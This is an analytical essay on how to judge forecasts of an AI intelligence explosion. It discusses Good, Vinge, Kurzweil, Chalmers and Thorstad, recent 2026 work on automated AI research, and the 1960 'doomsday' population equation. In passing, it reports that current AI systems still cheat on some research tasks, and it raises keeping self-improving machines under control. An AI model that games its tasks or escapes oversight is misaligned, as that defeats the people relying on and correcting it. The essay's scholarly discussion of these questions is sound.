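# Singularity forecasting: how to judge predictions of an intelligence explosion that lack engineering detail

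## What a forecast of an intelligence explosion claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next more effective, so that capability rises very fast. People have been predicting dates for it since the 1960s. It is often called the "technological singularity", a broader and looser term for a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human affairs. Some forecasts start from measured quantities, but many start from a general argument about runaway improvement and include no quantities.

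Two predictions from 1965 show the difference. In April of that year, the engineer Gordon Moore predicted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that a single chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. The complexity of the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year for the previous four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten more years, as he wrote in a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which takes a chip of about 64 components to about 65,000. The Los Angeles Times counts nine doublings over the decade, so the estimate was within a factor of two. In 1975 Moore reviewed the forecast, listed what had kept the trend going (photolithography, wafer size, process technology and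 cleverer circuits), and slowed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The statistician I. J. Good made the other prediction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far cleverer than any human within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He expected the machine to set off an intelligence explosion and transform society "in an unimaginable way". Good openly presented this as opinion and told readers that "no blueprint will be suggested". He did give some engineering detail about the first machine. He guessed that it would use a very large artificial neural network, learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language well, and he tried out a price of ten dollars per artificial neuron. But he did not estimate how long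 the machine would take to design a better one, or how much better that one would be.

The comparison is a little unfair to Good, because Moore had four years of data on a product that factories already made, and nobody can have data on a machine that does not exist. Still, both forecasts can be judged by what a reader could have measured in 1970 to find out whether they were going wrong. Readers could check Moore's forecast by counting components, but Good's gave them nothing to measure.

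### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good's original argument is only a few lines long. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

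Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its better-known name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from machines that design machines, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

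In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea part of a general theory of technological progress and drew his dates from long trends in computing. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each stage of progress supplies the methods for building the next. Under this law, success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises. When one technique, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, another replaces it.

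### What "singularity" can mean

These three writers describe different events. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" and found three main groups among them. The first is Kurzweil's accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it. The second, which Sandberg attributes to Vinge, is a limit of prediction, a point past which people with today's knowledge cannot foresee anything. Vinge describes it as the point where "our models must be discarded". The third is Good's intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still and become superintelligent.

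Any of these could happen without the others. Technology might accelerate for a century with humans doing all the research. An intelligence explosion might stop early and leave a future that people could predict quite well. So even a long, smooth chart of falling computer prices is evidence of accelerating change but doesn't show whether AI research feeds back on itself.

Sandberg's other six meanings are technology in general speeding up its own development; the arrival of superintelligence by any route; a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the appearance of many-celled life; a crisis caused by growing complexity; the point on an S-shaped curve where growth begins to slow; and progress at an infinite rate, which few if any people find plausible. A person who forecasts a singularity may therefore mean that progress is about to speed up sharply or to slow down. Sandberg adds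 that the event could be confined to one small group or spread over the whole economy, and could happen as fast as computers operate or as slowly as historical change.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI does some or all of the research that produces better AI. People now use the term almost interchangeably with "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses it very inclusively, covering cases where humans still do almost all the work, where AI does everything, and where the gains soon stop. On that usage, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and it may or may not lead to an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a checkable definition of the explosion itself, as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that packs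 years of advances into months or less.

### Four questions

A forecast of an intelligence explosion can answer up to four questions, and the evidence for each is different.

- Is it possible? This turns on whether any mechanism allows improvement to feed on itself faster than new improvements get harder to find.
- Will it happen? A possible process may never start, because a government forbids it, the money runs out or a war destroys the chip factories.
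- How fast would it go? Years of progress might fit into a few months, or the speed-up might be mild enough for institutions to follow.
- When would it start?

Someone can consistently believe that an intelligence explosion is possible and even probable, but that it would unfold slowly and is a hundred years away. Writers often fail to separate these questions of possibility, probability, speed and timing. Vinge explicitly moves from possibility to inevitability: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings such a military and economic advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. That may be right, but it is a claim about how governments and companies behave, which no fact about computers could establish.

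A calculation by Chan and colleagues estimates how fast AI progress could accelerate, but it is easily mistaken for evidence about when that would happen. They start from estimates of the returns to research in three subfields of AI, meaning the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 means that AI labour alone can make progress accelerate. They then assume that AI does all AI research, that the returns stay at these levels and that no other bottleneck appears. On these assumptions, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

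The year and a half in this calculation starts on the day AI research becomes fully automatic, whether that day comes in 2028 or 2058, so the calculation doesn't forecast a date. For dates, the paper uses other evidence, mainly the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Some tentative extrapolations of recent trends have AI carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028, which would still fall short of fully automating research.

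Sceptics make a similar mistake when they conclude from a missed date that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. The miss counts against the forecaster's timing and perhaps against the method behind it, but it is very weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

### Four kinds of growth

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve, and everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish the possible shapes. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that rises without limit, so it eventually outpaces every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law and would reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

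Every column in the table starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years. The hyperbolic column follows a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The super-exponential column has one doubling in the first two years, two in the next two years, then four, then eight.

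| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential, never infinite | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

Someone who measured only at the start and after two years could not tell which column applied. By year eight the columns differ greatly, so a forecaster's choice of curve largely determines the conclusion.

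Moore's yearly doubling was exponential, but it was not an explosion in Good's sense. Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" is imprecise by this standard, since he also expected each new generation of minds to arrive on a shorter timescale than the last. The infinity in the hyperbolic column means that the model must fail before year four. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite, and reports that Kurzweil himself could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. So the common objection that nothing in nature goes to infinity, though true, applies to almost no actual forecast. An intelligence explosion does not need a super-exponential curve either. If AI progress jumped from one steady exponential to another ten times as steep, years of advances would fit into months.

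### What counts as engineering detail

Engineering detail here means a statement of which process produces the improvement, at what rate, with what inputs and subject to what bottlenecks, precise enough for someone to measure. The prediction that "AI will design better AI, faster and faster" has no such detail. An invented forecast with such detail would be: AI systems doing all the software research at one company will halve the computing power needed to reach a given test score every four months, with no new chips and no training run shorter than three months. This forecast may be badly wrong, but anyone with access to the company's records could find that out within a year.

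Forecasts vary in how much detail they give. Vinge gave no rate for his runaway, but he did say that if it failed to happen, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Chan and colleagues give much more detail. They specify the process, better software on existing hardware, and discuss what might slow it down: ideas that get harder to find, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They have numbers for some of these, but no empirical data on how strongly hard-to-automate tasks would slow progress and no direct evidence on the slow steps.

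A few companies hold much of the missing information. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how automated AI research will develop, and said that public knowledge of this research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

### Why it matters in late 2026

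For most of its history, the debate about an intelligence explosion concerned machines that didn't exist. AI now does part of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. They still cheat on some tasks and fail others that experienced researchers can do.

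The paper that collects these figures was published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). They call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close, and they warn that once an explosion begins it may be too late to act. Their first request to governments is for better measurement, with companies reporting how much of their research AI performs, how quickly their systems improve, and how they divide their research spending between people,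 experiments and AI labour.

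## What the general argument supports and where it stops

Good's argument is so short that its critics and defenders can easily talk past each other. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the link that breaks:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon after there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
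3. If there is AI of that kind, then soon after there will be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds "absent defeaters", and together they lead to superintelligence "before too long".

Chalmers offers two main arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Intelligence may have evolved only a handful of times in the universe, by extraordinary luck, and anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live in a place where it did. Chalmers then gave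 the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries. Human-level AI has become easier to believe in since he wrote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level general AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

Whether human-level AI leads to something more intelligent depends on how people build it. Chalmers's argument requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because engineers can improve the learning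 algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise has held up well. It is also easy to satisfy, because a single modest improvement on human-level intelligence would be enough.

### The proportionality assumption

The argument depends most on the step to superintelligence. Chalmers takes the first AI that is more intelligent than its creator and calls the difference between them δ. If that AI and each of its successors can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, their intelligence eventually exceeds any given level. This follows by simple induction, but the condition is hard to establish. To support it, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

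If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite number of generations adds up to a gain of only about 21%. Chalmers gave this second case as an example of how the thesis might fail. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would reach a limit, and Chalmers answered that his definitions require a gain of at least δ every time. That answer preserves the induction but leaves open whether real systems would meet the requirement. Chalmers thought the whole argument might depend on this question, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

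His evidence for the thesis is thin. He argues that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing produced the computer while the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that a pattern will last through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that the example concerns a talent for design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis as a plausible guess.

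The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithm of the first. He therefore gives a second version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires some capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, and that correlates with other capacities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. On this version an explosion could be real but narrow, with programs getting better and better at writing programs while their grasp of, say, social problems hardly improved.

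### Defeaters, time words and the missing rate

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way, according to an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. That reading would make the conclusion nearly empty, and Chalmers's paper explicitly excludes it. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a decision by the AI systems not to build successors. Diminishing returns would not count, because then the systems would lack the capacity itself. Chalmers concedes that the line is blurry for resource limits. If a chip shortage counts as a defeater, the argument could be sound even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

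Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he also treats as within centuries, perhaps allowing an extra century.

He chose these values to be cautious and did not derive them from the premises. His step-by-step case for superintelligence leaves out "soon after". To put it back, he adds the assumption that AI above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. This is a reason to expect shorter steps, but it doesn't determine how long they take. The book draft *Ethics and Superintelligence* defends the same argument with "within 150 years" for "before long" and "within two decades" for "soon after", and the logic works equally well. With the same premises about capacity, the hundredfold gain in the 10% example above takes less than a year if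 each generation takes a week, and 490 years if each takes a decade.

A date must therefore come from outside the argument. People who accepted similar reasoning have predicted that the decisive machine would arrive before 2000 (Good), in 2021 (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later dropped the estimate) and between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge). Some of these dates come from hardware trends, which Chalmers distrusted because he thought software was the main bottleneck. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, a judgement he based on the history of AI research.

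A forecast that takes its growth rate from past progress can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from the general argument. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant human effort, which he thought roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If so, improvement gets easier as systems get better, and growth becomes hyperbolic once the systems do the work themselves. But Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that the research effort needed to double chip capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. With that correction, the same history suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

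### Thorstad's objections and the best replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will then grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His five objections concern whether this growth will happen, how fast it would be and how far it would go. He says they do not show that it is physically impossible.

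Thorstad first argues that predicting accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The best reply is to defend a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version has far better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of the AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could bring safety-relevant changes in a short time. This reply concedes a real point to Thorstad, but it also makes his demand for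 evidence much weaker, because Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress packed into months, which requires nothing like a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

Thorstad's objection about declining research productivity has more data behind it. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research will face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

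That is true, but it covers only half of the feedback loop. Better AI also supplies more research effort, and progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find if that effort grows fast enough. The central estimates of returns to research from Chan and colleagues, all above 1, suggest that in AI software it could. Much then depends on how much effort each extra AI researcher adds. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. A reader of their paper objected that each human researcher brings new ideas and a different background, while copies of an AI system are identical. One of the authors answered that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates from a limited pool. The reader replied that a company staffed by copies of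 one brilliant engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots and become "a literal groupthink factory". Neither had a measurement to settle the question. This objection leaves an explosion possible and mostly concerns how fast it goes and how soon it fades.

A bottleneck slows the whole process however fast everything else becomes. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. AI development also depends on mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his own example supports only a limit on its speed. At ten times the normal pace, five years of progress take six months, which Chan and colleagues already count as an explosion. The objection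 is much stronger against growth to infinity. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity requires the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, to fall rapidly towards zero, which is impossible if any step has a fixed minimum duration. Measurement is needed to establish how tight the actual bottlenecks are.

Of the five objections, the one about physical constraints bears most directly on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Thorstad reasons from the end of Moore's law: the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly overheats the circuit, and new chip factories cost billions. Any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits. An intelligence explosion would be impossible if those limits lay just above the human level, but Thorstad gives no reason to think they do, and Chalmers argues that it would be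 surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the ceiling. Better software can also improve AI without smaller transistors. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that friction in finite systems usually bends such curves into an S shape. They add that nobody knows where the bend would come for automated AI research. If it came late, people living through the steep part of the curve would still see what looked like an explosion.

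Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

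The weak point here is again the choice of measure. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish is now a good candidate. Genewein and colleagues also read recent benchmark results as a sign that capabilities have lately grown faster than linearly. Thorstad can still ask why a system that finishes longer tasks should be proportionately better at designing its successor. This question again concerns the proportionality thesis, which affects the expected speed of an explosion more than its possibility.

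### Three tests for claims without a causal model

Arguments this general need to be checked differently from numerical forecasts. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction as anything that constrains what people should expect of the future. They sort predictions about AI into four types: dated milestones and outcomes; scenarios, which describe what follows if certain conditions hold; plans, which are claims that a certain course of action would succeed; and statements about problems or about the field as a whole, including claims that AI is impossible.

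Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish six methods of making predictions. A causal model, like those used in physics, predicts an outcome from its causes. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, and Armstrong and Sotala put Moore's law here. The outside view assumes a new case will behave like similar past cases. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, the authority of experts and the authority of non-experts. Many predictions combine several methods. Good supports his intelligence explosion scenario with a philosophical argument, but relies mainly on his own judgement for the milestone date, the end of the twentieth century. Armstrong and Sotala's database of dated AI predictions suggests that such judgement deserves little trust.

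Three of their tests are useful for judging a claim without a causal model. The first two suit any prediction, and they devised the third mainly for non-causal models. Good's claim is a suitable example. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good's sentence needs to be made more specific before it can be verified. It sets no size for "far behind" and no length of time for "then", so a slow improvement over two hundred years would fit it as well as a sudden one over a weekend. One reasonable verifiable version is that once AI does most of the work of designing AI, each further improvement of a given size will take less time than the one before, even with spending and chips held constant. A company with good records could find that to be false.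 Good might not have accepted this version, but Armstrong and Sotala allow for that, as long as the extraction isn't used to make a disliked claim look weak or a favourite one look strong. They warn that the extracted claim is often narrower than the original. For example, one researcher proved that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. This doesn't rule out AI, though it may seem to, because a machine could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

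A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that exposes the argument's hidden assumptions. Define a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that people may have no way to train the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. Anyone who accepts Good's sentence has to believe that AI design differs from teaching on these points. It may well differ, since engineers can add hardware to a machine but not to a pupil.

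Good's sentence rests on other assumptions too. He moves from "could design" to "there would be" without mentioning anything that might prevent the explosion. He assumes that progress is limited by clever design rather than by chips, experiments or time. He also compares the machine with "any man however clever", although large organisations now build advanced machines. A machine that surpasses every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than the thousands of people who built it. This last assumption matters less if people can run many copies of the machine, but then the forecast has to include the number of copies and the computing power to run them.

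Armstrong and Sotala test a prediction by asking whether it would still hold if the past had gone slightly differently, changing only things the model leaves out. By their account, Moore's law does well because it seems to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts another technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, does badly. Anyone who thinks the industrial revolution depended on a historical accident has to give up either that belief or the model.

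Good's conditional claim, that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design a better one, easily passes this test. It would be just as plausible if engineers had invented the transistor fifty years later, or if no government had ever funded AI research. His date fails, because either change would probably have delayed the machine until well after 2000. But the conditional passes partly because it mentions no historical events that could have gone differently. Its main weakness is uncertainty about how quickly good ideas for better AI run out, which this test can't assess because no alternative history would change it.

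### Constraints without dates

A prediction without a date can still be valuable if it rules out something definite. Armstrong and Sotala use the conservation of energy as an example of a prediction that only rules things out. It excludes perpetual-motion machines, and anything that would depend on them, at any date. The general argument for an intelligence explosion rules out very little. If no explosion comes for a century, defenders of the argument can say that a defeater intervened or that human-level AI arrived late.

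Other undated arguments show that something is possible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler called one way of making them exploratory engineering. The engineer uses only well-established physics to design a system that nobody can yet build, and leaves wide safety margins so that the conclusion holds even if some details are wrong. Drexler used the method in *Nanosystems* (1992) to analyse machines with parts of molecular size. If the analysis is right, it sets a lower limit on what technology can eventually do. It doesn't predict that anyone will build that particular design, and it gives no date, because the date depends on tools, money and interest, which the physics doesn't cover.

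Chalmers argues that because brains exist, physics permits human-level intelligence, and the remaining question is whether people can reproduce it. Nobody can point to an existing intelligence explosion in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be a detailed design for the feedback loop. It would specify which tasks the AI systems perform, how much computing power each round takes, and how large a gain each round delivers, with enough margin that the loop still accelerates if some of the estimates are several times too high. Even a flawless design would show only that an intelligence explosion is possible, not when it would happen. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a liquid-fuel rocket could carry people into space, but nobody could have used them to predict that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

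## Dates drawn from very long-run growth

The general argument for an intelligence explosion does not imply a date, so some forecasters look for one in history. The human population and the world economy have grown faster and faster over thousands of years. These forecasters fit a curve to that growth, extend it, and read off the year in which the curve becomes infinite. The most famous date from this method was Friday 13 November 2026.

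### The doomsday equation

The date comes from *Doomsday* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), a short paper in the journal *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be ‘Doomsday’* that Heinz von Foerster was a professor who worked on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and that his co-authors were two of his students.

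Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers rise along an S-shaped curve and level off. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans might be different, because people can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could form a more effective coalition against nature, which would raise living standards and let the population grow faster still. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people, which produces a hyperbolic growth curve.

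They found 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and used the method of least squares to choose the curve that passed closest to them. If N is the number of people and t is the year, the result was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is very close to 1, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left until 2026.87. That is 33 years from 1960, but about five months from the end of 2025. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average, which is very little for one formula covering two thousand years.

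The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of day was a joke. The date's calculated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The world had 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026, and the population was growing by 0.83% a year, according to United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. The formula gives roughly 475 billion for that day, and a growth rate of more than 250% a year. The table compares the formula's results with the actual population at several dates, using round figures from Gibbs, Statistics Times, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) and DataReportal's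 *Digital 2026*.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1925 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 475 | 8.3 |

### Why the curve broke

Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising. The population growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and has fallen by more than half since. Death rates kept falling, but birth rates fell further. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

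For most of the two thousand years, more food and better technology had meant more surviving children. Once people became richer and could control their fertility, they chose smaller families. A curve fitted to the 24 data points could not have predicted this change, because few people had lived in those conditions during the period the data covered.

The paper was more careful than its title. Its subtitle made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and its last page discussed how to stop that growth. The authors imagined a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some such regulation to arrive. Cohen's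 complaint, that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, is right about the equation but a little unfair to the paper. However, the authors had in mind measures such as laws and heavy taxes on large families. They did not foresee that the birth rate would halve largely because people wanted fewer children, and they had no way of estimating when this would happen.

The failure also took a long time to show in the world's total population, which stayed close to the forecast, and slightly above it, until about 1993. In the 1960s and 1970s the formula even did better than conventional demographic forecasts, which repeatedly came out too low, as TechSpot notes. Judged by the total alone, the forecast looked accurate for thirty years after its central assumption had failed, although checking the growth rate could have revealed the problem within a decade.

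The 1960 paper also included a calculation that made its forecast look better supported than it was. Using the formula and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin had shrunk to about ten years. But these margins measure how precisely the data fix the date when population becomes infinite if growth continues along a hyperbola. They don't allow for the chance that growth will leave that curve, which was the main risk.

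The authors also extended their curve backwards, partly for fun. It gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. So a curve that fits well over a long period can still be useless outside it.

### Kremer's feedback between people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a theory that explains why population might follow a hyperbola. Sandberg sets out the equations, which combine three assumptions:

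- Land is limited, so extra people add less and less output unless technology improves.
- Population rises until output per person falls back to the subsistence level. The state of technology therefore determines how many people can live.
- Each person has some chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.

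Suppose technology that is 1% better can support 2% more people, and technology improves by 0.05% a year. Population then grows by 0.1% a year. When the population has doubled, there are twice as many inventors, so technology improves by 0.1% a year and population grows by 0.2%. Since the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, population follows a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity.

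Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years, and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population for most of that time. He also compared human populations that were cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted and the seas rose. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these populations should have advanced furthest by the time European sailors reconnected them. As predicted, Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, which was ahead of Tasmania. This comparison is evidence for a causal link, which a curve fitted to world totals could not provide. However, it covers only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in their native crops and animals.

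The million-year population series is weaker evidence than its length suggests. TechSpot points out that researchers estimate ancient populations from sparse archaeological remains and from assumptions about technology, land use and population density. This risks circularity, because a researcher who assumes that primitive technology supported few people will produce figures in which technology and population rise together.

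Growth rates are even less certain than population totals, because each one depends on two uncertain estimates. Suppose the best guesses are 4 million people at one date and 5 million five thousand years later, which implies growth of about 0.004% a year. If both estimates are off by a factor of two, the population could have grown from 2 million to 10 million, seven times as fast, or shrunk from 8 million to 2.5 million. Errors of that size are plausible for such remote periods, and they could make a steady acceleration look like almost any other pattern.

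Modern data are far better, but adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the link between a large population and fast growth. The new observations cover a tiny part of the timeline but strongly influence the result because they include the largest populations that have ever existed. This weakens any extrapolation from Kremer's explanation more than it weakens his explanation of the past. His second assumption, that extra output turns into extra people, describes poor farming societies well but no longer describes most of the world, so the feedback he identified no longer works as it did.

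### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read the same sort of record differently. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he took estimates of total world output over about two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, were enough to fit them. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, about every 900 years in the farming mode, and about every six years in the industrial mode.

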